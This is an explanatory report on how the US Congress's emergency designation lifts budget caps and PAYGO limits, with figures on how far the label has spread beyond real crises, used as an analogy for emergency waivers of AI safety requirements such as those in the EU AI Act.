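# Emergency Exemptions from Budget Rules as a Precedent for Suspending AI Safety Requirements

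## What are emergency spending exemptions, and why compare them with AI safety rules?

An emergency spending exemption is a part of budget law that lets a legislature spend beyond its own limits in a crisis. In the United States, Congress uses an emergency designation, which is wording in a bill that labels spending or a tax change an emergency requirement. The government still pays out the money, but the cost doesn't count toward the limits. Congress made informal allowances for emergencies in the 1970s and 1980s and first wrote a formal procedure into law in 1990, according to *Budget Enforcement Rules* (Aherne, 2023), a guide from the research service that advises Congress.

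Congress has also used the emergency label for spending unrelated to crises. The Cato Institute, a think tank that argues for smaller government, says Congress turned a narrow exemption into a "pressure valve" for routine costs. Later sections cover how far that criticism holds.

Laws on artificial intelligence have begun to include emergency provisions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires a check on certain AI systems before anyone sells or uses them, but lets authorities waive it for exceptional reasons such as public security. Legislators writing AI rules elsewhere will have to decide whether to copy that provision. The US has more than three decades of experience with a broadly similar exception in its budget rules.

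### How Congress pays for things

Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that permits the spending. Apart from interest on the debt, federal spending is classed as mandatory or discretionary according to how Congress approves it, not how necessary it is. Mandatory spending is provided for by the same law that creates a programme. For example, Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance go to everyone who qualifies, with no yearly vote on the total. Discretionary spending needs a new decision every year and covers almost all of defence, the running costs of civilian agencies and medical care for veterans. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* uses June 2024 estimates to put mandatory spending at about 61 per cent of the budget and discretionary spending at 26 per cent, with interest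 making up the rest.

Congress provides discretionary money through twelve regular appropriations bills, due by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. It has been late with at least some of them every year since 1997. To keep agencies open in the meantime, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends funding. Current funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and at the start of the month the two parties were negotiating a short-term bill to follow it, as Rainey (2026) reported in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*.

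*Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) defines a supplemental appropriation as extra money provided during the current fiscal year, either because the regular amount has proved too small or because the regular bills did not cover the activity at all. In June 2026 the White House asked for a supplemental of $87.6 billion. The request included $67 billion for the Department of Defense, mostly for the Iran war, along with money for aid to farmers, help with an Ebola outbreak in Africa and restoration projects in Washington (ABC News, *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war*, 2026). Supplementals are also commonly used for disasters. In the *NGA Letter on disaster supplemental appropriations bill* (National Governors Association, 2026), two governors told Congress that it had last passed supplemental disaster funding in December 2024, and asked for more.

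"Supplemental" and "emergency" mean different things. Congress can pass a supplemental without the emergency label, and it can attach the label to money in another kind of bill. GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, a November 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, deals with emergency money in a full-year continuing resolution.

### The limits that the label lifts

A discretionary cap is a legal ceiling on the total that Congress may appropriate in a year. Congress had caps for fiscal years 1991 to 2002, 2012 to 2021, and most recently 2024 and 2025. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Are Discretionary Spending Caps and Do They Work* gives the original ceilings for those last two years as $1.59 trillion and $1.6 trillion. Fiscal year 2027, which began in October, has no enforceable caps, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*.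 The emergency label still matters without caps because Congress also sets spending levels for its own committees, usually through a budget resolution (a plan that binds its proceedings but never becomes law), and generally exempts emergency money from those levels too.

Mandatory spending and taxes have a different limit. Under pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rules, new laws that change either one must not together increase the deficit. The president's budget office keeps two running tallies of these laws' costs, averaged over five and ten years, and checks them after each session of Congress.

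Sequestration enforces both limits by automatically cutting many programmes at once. Suppose the defence cap were $900 billion and Congress appropriated $909 billion. The president would have to cancel $9 billion by taking the same percentage from every defence account that the law does not protect, or about 1 per cent if it protected none. If Congress and the president had both designated the extra $9 billion as emergency spending, the cap would have risen by $9 billion and no cut would have followed.

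Cuts of this sort are rare. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts one significant sequestration under the caps, in 2013, and none ever under the current PAYGO law. (A separate series of automatic cuts to mandatory programmes, left over from a failed deficit deal in 2011, still takes effect every year.)

Unlike sequestration, which follows a breach of the budget rules, a point of order can prevent one. While a bill is on the floor, a single member can object that it breaks a budget rule. In the House of Representatives, a simple majority can waive the objection in advance. In the Senate, waiving it often takes 60 of the 100 votes, which normally requires some votes from the other party, so the objection is a more serious obstacle there.

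### What counts as an AI safety requirement

An AI safety requirement is a binding duty to test, assess, report on, secure or restrict an AI system before or during its use. This excludes safety policies that companies write for themselves and can change at will.

Testing before release is the most obvious kind of safety requirement. The EU requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law before it goes on sale or into service. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure. The United States has no general federal equivalent. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was still asking Congress to create one, with testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before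 it adjourns*).

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. American states have moved ahead of Congress on this. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines the first year of California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

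Limits on use forbid some applications outright, however well the system performs. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, sets out both bans.

A crisis would affect these duties differently. A late incident report keeps most of its value, but a company that releases a system untested can't go back and test it before release. It is hard to think of an emergency that would call for lifting either of the two new bans, though a government might want to lift other limits on use, such as limits on police surveillance, after an attack. Whether AI safety rules should have an emergency exception may therefore depend on the duty.

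### The problem that both kinds of rule share

If a rule has no exceptions, officials who think it blocks a necessary response to a crisis can obey it and accept the harm, break it, or get it repealed. If they break or repeal it, the rule may not come back afterwards.

In 1985 Congress set fixed annual limits on the deficit that fell to zero over six years, with automatic cuts if it missed them. Saturno recounts that Congress loosened the timetable in 1987 and moved to spending caps and PAYGO in 1990. He does not trace either change to an emergency, so the episode shows only that a legislature can rewrite a target it finds too hard to meet.

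When a rule has an easy exception, anyone who finds the rule inconvenient can invoke the exception instead of breaking it, and after enough of that the rule constrains very little. This is the Cato Institute's complaint about emergency spending. By contrast, the White House's *Budget Process* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual budget documents, credits compliance with the caps to the combination of the threat of sequestration and the ability to adjust the limits for certain types of spending, including emergencies. On that account, the exception helped keep the rule in force. But Congress also raised the caps themselves several times, which made them easier to comply with.

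PAYGO has an emergency exception, but Congress often doesn't use it. Laws from the most recently completed session added costs of about $529 billion a year to the five-year tally and $444 billion a year to the ten-year one. Congress then set the balances to zero by law, without having to declare an emergency, and the cuts those balances would have triggered never happened. A well-designed exception can't do much to stop a legislature that is willing to switch off the rule with an ordinary law, and that applies to AI statutes as much as to budgets.

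Any exception short of that also needs someone to decide what an emergency is. In budget deals of 1987 and 1989, the president and Congress agreed to hold back extra spending "except in the case of dire emergency", but neither deal defined the phrase, as Aherne notes. Under the 1990 law, Congress and the president both had to agree to a designation, so the two parties that wanted to spend made the decision. The EU AI Act gives this decision mainly to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that oversee products on sale. But under the European Commission's *Recital 130*, an explanatory paragraph at the head of the Act, the police and civil protection services may in some situations start using an unchecked system and request permission during or after the use. In both systems, whoever wants the exception has some power to grant it, at least temporarily.

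### Four things that look alike

Governments can relieve people of a duty in several ways, and only some of them involve emergencies. Counting them all as emergency exceptions makes such exceptions seem more common than they are.

An exception written into a rule is part of the rule, and the legislature has considered in advance who may invoke it and on what grounds. Examples include the emergency designation and the EU provision, which lists public security, life and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets as grounds. Someone must invoke the exception in each case, and the duty continues for everyone else.

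A general emergency power is separate from the rule it can suspend. The head of government usually holds it, it covers many subjects, and the legislators who wrote the rule may not have considered it. The Cato Institute describes a "laundry list" of extraordinary powers that American presidents of both parties have used for partisan ends. In a crisis, a government could use one of these powers to suspend an AI law's safety requirements even if the law contains no emergency exception.

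Under a permanent exclusion, the duty never applies. PAYGO does not count changes to Social Security or the Postal Service, though the White House concedes that these changes may have a real effect on the deficit. The EU AI Act likewise leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For someone who wants to escape a rule, an exclusion is far more useful than a waiver because it does not depend on a crisis or expire, and there is no decision to defend.

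Finally, a legislature can postpone the date a rule takes effect. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Nobody had to show that there was an emergency, and every company with such a system got the same sixteen months. The delay also leaves the emergency exception to the pre-market check with little to suspend until the check applies to these systems.

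One of these devices can turn into another. Congress labeled some of the money in the 2021 infrastructure law as emergency spending at a time when no caps were in force. When it brought caps back in 2023, it directed that this money not count against them, which turned the emergency exception into something close to an exclusion.

### An argument by analogy

No published work appears to make the full comparison between emergency spending and AI safety rules. Using one to learn about the other is an argument by analogy, and the following sections test that analogy against the budget record, fiscal rules abroad, and cases where governments waived safety rules in a crisis.

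There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. Congress makes the budget rules it must follow, so it can exempt itself, whereas an AI company has to persuade an official to exempt it from rules someone else made. A government agency that wants to use AI is closer to the position of Congress. Emergency spending is also easier to track than skipped safety tests. The budget office could report that it had raised the caps for fiscal year 2021 by around $193 billion to make room for emergency spending, a figure that Aherne cites, but no comparable total exists for skipped tests.

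The stakes also differ, because a government can pay down a debt it took on for a bad reason but may not be able to undo the harm from an untested AI system. This is an argument for a much tighter exception than the one in budget law. But if the untested system would help stop an epidemic, the harm from waiting may be just as hard to undo.

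## How does the emergency label lift budget limits?

As Aherne explains, Congress can designate a provision as an emergency just by saying so in the text. It doesn't first have to declare an emergency or find that one exists. For example, one sentence in a 2021 law that raised aid for Americans brought home from abroad labels the law's amounts "an emergency requirement" and cites the budget rule that would otherwise apply.

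Some budget rules then raise the limit by the amount of the labelled money, while others don't count that money against the limit, which has the same arithmetic effect.

### How a cap rises

When Congress has capped discretionary spending, the emergency label works through section 251(b)(2)(A) of the Deficit Control Act, the 1985 law that also contains the rules for automatic cuts. The clause, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), requires Congress to designate the money "on an account by account basis". An appropriations bill divides its money among separate accounts, so Congress has to label the money in particular accounts and can't call a whole bill an emergency.

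While the bill is on the floor, the chairs of the House and Senate budget committees use section 314 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to raise Congress's self-imposed spending levels by the amount of the emergency money. Nobody can then object that this money takes the bill over those levels. The increase lasts if the bill becomes law.

The president must then designate the same money as emergency spending, separately from signing the bill. *Emergency Spending* (Saturno, 2007) reports that in the 1990s, when Congress applied the label first, it usually barred agencies from using the money until the president had agreed to the label too. Without that condition, a president could have spent the money without designating it, leaving Congress over its own cap.

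After the session ends, the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), calculates the final caps. It must add the full amount of designated money to them, and Aherne notes that this adjustment can be "up to any amount". Disaster relief has a separate adjustment, limited by a formula based on spending in past years. If spending still exceeds the adjusted cap, the president must order cuts within 15 days of the end of the session. A later law that breaks the cap before 1 July triggers another round of cuts.

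### A worked example

Suppose the cap is $100 billion and Congress passes a single bill that provides $104 billion, breaching the cap by $4 billion. If the law protects no accounts, the U.S. Code's *Enforcing discretionary spending limits* (2023) requires a uniform cut of $4 billion divided by $104 billion, or about 3.8 per cent. An account with $26 billion loses $1 billion, and an account with $520 million loses $20 million.

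Now suppose Congress labels $4 billion of routine building maintenance in the same bill as an emergency, and the president agrees. The cap rises to $104 billion and the cut no longer applies, although the bill spends the same amount as before.

If Congress labels only $3 billion, the cap rises to $103 billion and spending still exceeds it by $1 billion. Every account is then cut by just under 1 per cent, including those holding the emergency money, because the label does not shield an account from a cut that other spending has caused.

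The emergency label can also make room for other spending. Suppose a bill instead provides exactly $100 billion, including the $4 billion for maintenance, and so fits under the cap. If Congress labels the maintenance an emergency, only $96 billion counts. Congress can then add a $4 billion research programme that nobody would call an emergency, and no cut follows. A legislator who cares only about research therefore has a reason to vote for calling maintenance an emergency.

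A real disaster can produce the same accounts. If Congress spends $100 billion on ordinary business and then $4 billion on an unexpected flood, the total is again $104 billion, with $4 billion labelled as emergency spending and an adjusted cap of $104 billion. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether Congress would have paid for the labelled items anyway.

Congress can also free some room without mislabelling anything. *Budgeting for Emergency Spending* (Blum, 1998) describes how this worked under the caps of the 1990s. It is testimony from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Presidents usually requested, and Congress usually provided, less than might be needed in the accounts that pay for emergencies. When that money ran short, Congress added more in a supplemental bill. The disaster could be real, but Congress had left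 part of a foreseeable cost out of the regular bill and used the space for something else.

This motive for misuse depends on having a limit on a total, and most AI safety requirements apply to each system separately. Waiving a test for one system does not relax the requirements for the developer's next one. An AI exception would therefore probably not create this motive, though a developer would still have the more obvious motive of avoiding the test. A rule that capped a total, such as the computing power a company may use for training, would create the same motive as a budget limit.

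### Mandatory spending and taxes

For mandatory spending and taxes, Section 4(g) of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires OMB and CBO to leave the cost of a provision designated as an emergency out of their estimates. For example, OMB estimated that the 2021 law on aid for returning Americans would add $2 million to the deficit. It entered that sum on the PAYGO tally, then subtracted it before calculating the total that could trigger cuts.

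Congress has used the label much less for this kind of legislation. Saturno counts four uses between 1990 and 2002, when an earlier PAYGO law was in force. Nearly all the money Congress labelled in those years was discretionary.

Each chamber also has its own PAYGO rule, which members enforce through points of order. The House version, known as cut-as-you-go or CUTGO, forbids bills that would cause a net increase in mandatory spending over roughly the next five or ten years. It does not count taxes, so a tax cut needs no offset and a tax increase can't pay for new spending. The Senate version counts both mandatory spending and taxes. Both rules exempt emergency provisions, but the House exemption does not cover amendments offered on the floor, so a member can't exempt a costly amendment by labeling it an emergency.

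### How senators can strike the label

Under section 314(e) of the Budget Act, a single senator can challenge an emergency label by raising a point of order. The label then comes out of the bill unless three-fifths of the Senate votes to keep it, which takes 60 votes when no more than one seat is vacant. Once the label is removed, senators may not restore it through a floor amendment. Statutory PAYGO allows a matching point of order for mandatory spending and taxes.

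If the label is struck, the money stays in the bill. In the example, the Senate would then have a $104 billion bill and a $100 billion cap. Another senator could object that the bill breaks the cap, and waiving that objection also takes 60 votes. If the Senate waived it and the bill became law, the 3.8 per cent cut would follow. So if somebody objects, the bill's supporters need either 60 votes at one of the two stages or $4 billion of savings. If no senator objects, the label stays in without a separate vote.

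The 60-vote threshold is less secure than it looks. It rested on a temporary rule that expired on 30 September 2025, after which a simple majority was enough. The fiscal 2026 budget resolution restored the threshold permanently. Both chambers adopted the resolution in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026). The Senate vote was 50 to 48, and the resolution acknowledges each chamber's constitutional right to change such rules at any time. The seven-month lapse may have mattered little, since most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate anyway.

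The House relies on simple majorities. When a PAYGO bill contains an emergency label, the chair must ask members to vote on whether to consider the bill. Another House rule, dating from 1995, bars committees and members from adding ordinary spending to an appropriations bill that carries the label, though they may add cancellations of earlier spending. The rule does not test whether the labelled items deserve the label.

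### From contingency allowances to a legal exemption

Congress first tried to plan for emergencies inside the budget. The Budget Act of 1974 required the yearly budget resolution to include an allowance for "contingencies", and the president's budget to include one for costs that nobody could anticipate or control. The act put no limit on supplemental appropriations, and without a binding ceiling, emergency spending had little to be exempt from.

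The fixed deficit limits of 1985 made extra spending harder to accommodate. OMB began telling agencies that wanted a supplemental appropriation to propose cancelling money elsewhere, unless they could fully justify not doing so. The deals of 1987 and 1989 capped appropriations but required no such offsets for "dire" emergencies, a term they did not define. Blum repeated a joke that this condition "merely made all emergencies dire ones".

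The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced these understandings with law. It limited the cost of new legislation, which Congress controls, instead of the forecast deficit, which a recession can raise without a vote in Congress. Either the president or Congress could now propose an emergency designation for the other to approve. The Persian Gulf War needed no designation because the act exempted it automatically.

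The 1990 act did not define an emergency or limit how often or for what Congress could use the label. Saturno presents this as a trade-off, because it gave Congress and the president as much flexibility as possible but led some members to complain that the label could cover ordinary spending. In 1998, Blum described emergency spending as "whatever the Congress and the President deem it to be".

Congress extended the system in 1993 and 1997, and the 1997 extension also exempted emergency money from the levels in congressional budget resolutions. The complaints led to the House rule of 1995 and, in 1999, to the first version of the Senate's 60-vote objection. From 2000 the objection did not apply to discretionary defence spending, and the Senate kept this exception when it renewed the rule for fiscal 2004.

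### The five-part test

In 1991 OMB drafted five criteria for emergency spending, which had to be necessary, sudden, urgent, unforeseen and not permanent. Earthquake relief would normally qualify, but replacing an ageing fleet of aircraft would not, however badly the government needed new ones, because aircraft wear out slowly and on a known schedule.

These criteria were guidance from the president's budget office and did not bind Congress. Congress put most of them into law twenty years later through the Budget Control Act of 2011, which brought back the caps and added definitions of "emergency" and "unanticipated" to section 250(c) of the Deficit Control Act. Congress used the same wording in its fiscal 2026 budget resolution, where it applies to the House.

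| OMB's criterion, 1991 | OMB's explanation | The later definition |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Essential or vital, and more than useful | Needed to prevent, reduce or respond to loss of life or property, or a threat to national security |
| Sudden | Comes into being quickly, without building up over time | Almost the same |
| Urgent | A pressing need that requires immediate action | The same |
| Unforeseen | Not predictable or anticipated | Not predicted or anticipated |
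| Not permanent | The need is temporary | The same |

Two of the changes matter. The first replaced "necessary" with a list of purposes, which is narrower in one respect because it excludes spending that is vital for some other reason, such as keeping a school programme open. The second loosened the meaning of "unforeseen". OMB's wording excluded any need that anyone could have predicted, but the later wording could allow such a need if nobody had in fact predicted it, which rewards poor planning.

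Most of the test became law, but the wording of section 251(b)(2)(A) suggests that the exemption does not depend on it. The cap rises when Congress and the president both designate the money as emergency spending. The clause does not require either of them to show that the spending meets the definition, or require OMB to check before raising the cap. Senators can still cite the definition when they object to a label. An AI law would have the same gap if it defined an emergency carefully but released companies from a duty whenever an official declared one.

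In 1998, when Congress was debating whether to adopt written criteria for the emergency label, Blum thought they might give opponents of a label objective grounds to contest it. He also warned that they might have no effect beyond adding a few standard paragraphs to every emergency bill.

The House and Senate failed to agree on a budget resolution for fiscal 2007, so each set its own rules for emergency spending. The House required its committees to explain how each provision designated as an emergency met a set of criteria, and it included a $6.45 billion reserve for emergency spending in its budget plan. The Senate limited the total amount that the emergency label could exempt.

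### What happens when the caps expire

The discretionary label loses its legal basis whenever Congress lets the caps lapse, because sections 251 and 314 then have no cap to adjust. This happened after fiscal 2002. Congress kept the label by writing a substitute into its budget resolutions, starting with the one for fiscal 2004. The substitute's stated purpose was to let Congress exempt emergencies from that resolution's own limits now that the statutory caps had lapsed.

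Statutory PAYGO returned in 2010, and the caps returned for fiscal 2012. The 2011 act that restored the caps also created separate categories for war costs and disaster relief, which Congress had previously paid for under the emergency label. When those caps ended after fiscal 2021, Congress went back to budget resolutions for two years. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 then set caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025, again allowing adjustments for emergency spending.

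Those caps no longer bind in fiscal 2026, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes, so overspending on annual appropriations can't trigger automatic cuts. For those appropriations, the label now lifts only limits that Congress enforces through points of order. For mandatory spending and taxes, the label still prevents a cost from counting towards PAYGO cuts.

| Limit | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
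|---|---|---|
| Statutory caps | None to lift | None to lift |
| House budget levels | Label lifts them | Exemption continues, but no joint resolution has set new levels |
| Senate budget levels | Label lifts them | Exemption continues, but no joint resolution has set new levels |
| Senate PAYGO and deficit objections | Label lifts them | Label lifts them |
| House CUTGO rule | Label lifts it | Label lifts it, if the House renews the rule in January |
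| Statutory PAYGO | Label lifts it | Label lifts it |

The House exemption comes from section 4108 of the fiscal 2026 budget resolution, which says designated appropriations do not count "for any purpose" there. The Senate's comes from the fiscal 2022 resolution, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in April 2026. It is less clear whether senators can use section 314(e) to strike a label in a year without caps, because that objection applies to designations made under the cap law. The PAYGO objection doesn't depend on caps.

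Congress has not agreed on a new budget resolution for fiscal 2027, and a resolution takes effect only when both chambers adopt the same text. The House adopted its version by 216 votes to 214 on 22 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026). That text has a separate section on emergency requirements (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026) reported that Senate Republicans had put off their version until the autumn. The effort had stalled by late November, according to an NBC News report relayed in Lynch's *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*.

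That leaves the April resolution, whose House exemption names no fiscal year and so appears to cover bills for 2027 as well. But the resolution gives the appropriations committees a spending allocation only for 2026. Unless a chamber sets a 2027 figure another way, such as through a deeming resolution (a substitute for a budget resolution), the emergency label can lift fewer limits on next year's regular spending bills than it could on this year's.

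The drafts for 2027 suggest that Congress would keep the exemption much as it is. Senator Ron Johnson, the Senate budget chair, introduced one in August that repeats the House exemption and definition word for word. The text, in the Congressional Record (2026), also lets budget levels rise for several predictable costs, with a ceiling on each, such as $2.95 billion for wildfire suppression, but it sets no ceiling on emergency spending.

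Congress can also get past most of these limits without calling anything an emergency. The April resolution started reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. It directed the committees responsible for homeland security and the judiciary to draft legislation that could add up to $140 billion to deficits over ten years. It also let the budget chairs raise the spending levels to fit and set aside the Senate's PAYGO and deficit objections for that bill. The House's 2027 resolution was meant to begin the same process for a $95 billion package, mostly for the Iran war. A party with a narrow majority may find this route easier than the emergency label because it does not need 60 votes in the Senate.

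## How far has the label spread beyond emergencies?

Between 1991 and 2025 Congress exempted about $9.6 trillion from its budget limits as emergency spending, according to an estimate Dominik Lett compiled for the Cato Institute in September 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the total is $12.5 trillion, about as much as Congress spent over the same period on veterans' programmes and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) combined. Lett estimates the interest on that money at another $2.5 trillion.

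These figures cover everything Congress exempted, including its response to the covid pandemic, so they don't measure misuse. Measuring misuse would require checking each item for drift, the spread of the exemption to uses that don't meet its original purpose. No published count appears to do this for all 35 years, but documented cases show how drift happens and, for some, how much money was involved.

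### How Cato reached its total

No government body regularly adds up emergency spending, so Lett built the series from individual laws. The series combines labelled money in the regular annual bills, labelled money in supplementals, and mandatory spending that Congress exempted from PAYGO. It starts in 1991 because the 1990 law created the label in its present form.

The series measures budget authority, which is legal permission to spend, because agencies publish too little about what they paid out. Where possible, Lett used ten-year cost estimates for each law. He warns that the true cost could be significantly higher.

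The count includes war and disaster money that Congress exempted through separate categories after 2011, so a count of only the money labelled as emergency spending would be lower. It leaves out some laws that critics might want to include, such as the one that reset the PAYGO tallies, because Lett counted only laws that were clearly about an emergency from the start.

The interest estimate is rougher. Lett assumed that the government borrowed every emergency dollar, except in the surplus years of 1998 to 2001, and paid the average rate on its marketable debt. But according to *Emergency Spending Under the Budget Enforcement Act*, a CBO memorandum by Hays and Davis (1998), foreign governments covered the whole cost of the 1991 Gulf War, and in some years from 1994 on Congress cancelled other spending to pay for emergency supplementals. These sums were small compared with later emergency spending,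 so correcting for them wouldn't change the estimate much.

The Cato Institute's paper argues that Congress should pay for each emergency with later spending cuts. The institute's small-government outlook affects the paper's examples and vocabulary ("abuse", "pork") more than its arithmetic, and Lett has published the summary data. The paper's summary puts emergency money at 9 per cent of all federal budget authority since 1991, but the main text puts it at 8 per cent. Both give 11 per cent for the past decade.

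### Official figures for the 1990s

CBO made its own count of the label's first nine years, at the request of the chairman of the House Budget Committee.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ billion) | Defence | Non-defence | Accounts with emergency money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 1.5 | 43 |
| 1992 | 16.2 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 93 |
| 1993 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 59 |
| 1994 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 62 |
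| 1995 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 48 |
| 1996 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 61 |
| 1997 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 110 |
| 1998 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 60 |
| 1999 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 104 |

The yearly totals add up to about $132 billion, less than 1.5 per cent of Cato's $9.6 trillion, although these nine years make up a quarter of the period Cato covers. CBO's table covers only appropriations, and the two PAYGO exemptions that Hays and Davis list separately would add about $6 billion. The 1999 figure also stops in November 1998, less than two months into that fiscal year. These omissions are far too small to explain the gap, so nearly all the growth must have come after the 1990s.

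The Gulf War accounts for most of the 1991 figure. Excluding the war, emergency appropriations averaged $8.9 billion a year. Cato's series starts in 1991, at 3 per cent of all budget authority. That share must include the war, since CBO found only $1.5 billion of other emergency money that year.

Although the sums were small, the label already covered a wide range of purposes. Hays and Davis found that nearly every major domestic department or independent agency had received emergency money at some point. They also note that most of this money came in supplemental appropriations until 1999, when Congress put $21.4 billion into a single law alongside eight regular appropriations bills.

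### How much of the money answered real crises

Mandatory spending makes up about $6 trillion of Cato's inflation-adjusted total, and five laws account for 87 per cent of that. Three were pandemic laws, together worth $4.4 trillion: the CARES Act, the American Rescue Plan Act, and the Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act. The other two, together worth $824 billion, followed the 2008 financial crisis: the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act and the American Taxpayer Relief Act.

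The five laws total $5.2 trillion, or about 42 per cent of all the emergency money in the series. Congress provided another $2.4 trillion of discretionary money in 2008, 2009 and 2020 to 2022, mostly in response to the same two crises. Including that money brings the share to about 61 per cent. This figure is somewhat too high, because the $2.4 trillion may include war and disaster money from those years, but it suggests that most of the dollars went to two events that almost anyone would call emergencies.

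By the Cato Institute's count, emergency money was 5 per cent of budget authority in 2004, during the Iraq war, and 17 per cent in 2009. In 2020 it reached $3 trillion, a third of all budget authority. The 11 per cent average for the past decade includes the pandemic, so it is weak evidence that Congress is using the label more freely in ordinary years.

A law passed for a crisis can contain spending that has little to do with that crisis. The American Taxpayer Relief Act became law in January 2013, more than three years after the recession officially ended. Lett's examples of wasteful pandemic spending include $12 million to renovate a minor league baseball stadium in New York state and $6.6 million for irrigation at two golf courses in Colorado.

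Lett also cites an Associated Press estimate that $403 billion of pandemic relief was stolen, wasted or misspent, about a tenth of what the government had paid out. Most of that is probably separate from drift. If someone collects unemployment benefits under a false name, officials have failed to check the claim, but Congress may still have been right to call the programme an emergency measure.

### Unrelated items added to crisis bills

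Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in October 2012, and Congress passed a supplemental spending bill for the damage early the next year. The Cato Institute points out that the bill also contained money for salmon fisheries in Alaska and for expanding a train service in New York. The fisheries may have had a crisis of their own, but the storm didn't cause it. Helping them needed a separate justification, and putting the money in a bill for hurricane victims made it less likely that anyone would ask for one.

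Lett lists a dozen other items from past supplementals, including $231,000 for abstinence education and related services at a church charity in Pennsylvania, $3.3 million for a music copyright dispute with the European Communities, $5 million for a fish hatchery and $140 million for shipyards on the Gulf Coast. The dozen items total about $304 million, though some may never have carried the emergency label.

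The list is meant to illustrate the practice, not measure it. The amounts are tiny beside the trillions in the series, but the weaker oversight of supplementals may matter more than the size of the items. According to Lett, the congressional audit office, GAO, found in 2008 that supplementals got less oversight than regular spending. Lett adds that they often funded unrelated priorities.

How Congress applies the label affects how easily unrelated items can share it. In the 1990s, as Hays and Davis describe, Congress sometimes passed stand-alone bills designated entirely as emergency spending. Everything in such a bill was exempt, whatever its purpose. The present cap law requires labelling account by account, which makes a weak case easier to spot but doesn't stop anyone from labelling it.

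An AI safety law could have the same problem if it let an official waive testing for all of a developer's systems. A company with one system that helped track an epidemic might then release its other products untested. Limiting each waiver to a named system and use would avoid this.

### Routine costs relabelled

Congress has also applied the label to costs that come up every year or that it knew about long in advance. For example, it labelled money for the 2000 census an emergency requirement, even though the Constitution requires a count every ten years.

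The Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, which helps poorer households with their energy bills, is a longer-running case. Its money carried the emergency label in the regular appropriations for every year from 1992 to 1999. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the committee's bill for fiscal 2027, still uses the label, recommending $1 billion of "emergency supplemental" money for the programme.

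The committee lists this $1 billion separately from the $209.9 billion of ordinary discretionary money that it describes as consistent with the subcommittee's spending allocation. If the heating aid had to fit within the allocation, the subcommittee would have to find $1 billion of savings elsewhere in the bill. Calling the money supplemental is also odd, since it is in a regular annual bill. Congress can't know a year ahead how cold the winter will be or what fuel will cost, which is a reason to hold some money in reserve, but it can foresee that winter will come.

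#### Disasters that come every year

The Disaster Relief Fund, the main federal account for responding to disasters, is harder to judge. Congress is supposed to pay for it through regular appropriations, but about 70 per cent of its money between 1964 and 2020 came from supplemental appropriations, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited by the Cato Institute. The agency that runs the fund received emergency money every year from 1992 to 1999. Similarly, Congress labelled firefighting money for the Forest Service and the Interior Department as emergency spending in the regular bills every year from 1993 to 1999 except 1998.

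Whether this counts as drift depends on whether the individual disaster or the yearly cost has to be unforeseen. Nobody can say in January which town a hurricane will hit in September, but the cost of an average hurricane season is much easier to predict. The emergency label therefore suits the part of a bad year's cost that is above the average, and is hard to defend for the rest. The available totals don't separate the two parts, so they can't show how much of the fund's money was drift.

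#### New uses in 1999

The 1999 law shows how quickly the list of purposes could grow. Hays and Davis identify several uses for which Congress had never before provided emergency money, including $1 billion for missile defence and $200 million for the military health programme. The stated reason for the health money was "to address funding shortfalls and other requirements". A shortfall can result from an emergency or from Congress providing too little in the first place.

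Farmers received price support under the emergency label for the first time, partly to compensate them for lost export markets. Earlier emergency money had covered crop losses, such as those from bad weather. The law cited the government's failure "to pursue trade opportunities aggressively" as one of the causes, so Congress was treating the effects of the government's own trade policy as an emergency.

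The same law labelled money for repairing computers that might fail when the year 2000 began as emergency spending, though the date was no surprise. Hays and Davis offer the partial defence that the size of the job was hard to determine in advance. That would justify some flexibility about the amount, but it doesn't make the need sudden.

#### Salaries and rent in 2024

By 2024 the label covered ordinary staff costs. The Cato Institute lists eleven items that Congress approved that year:

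| Agency | Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | Rental assistance | 8,000 |
| NASA | Exploration, with no purpose specified | 450 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Salaries and expenses | 328 |
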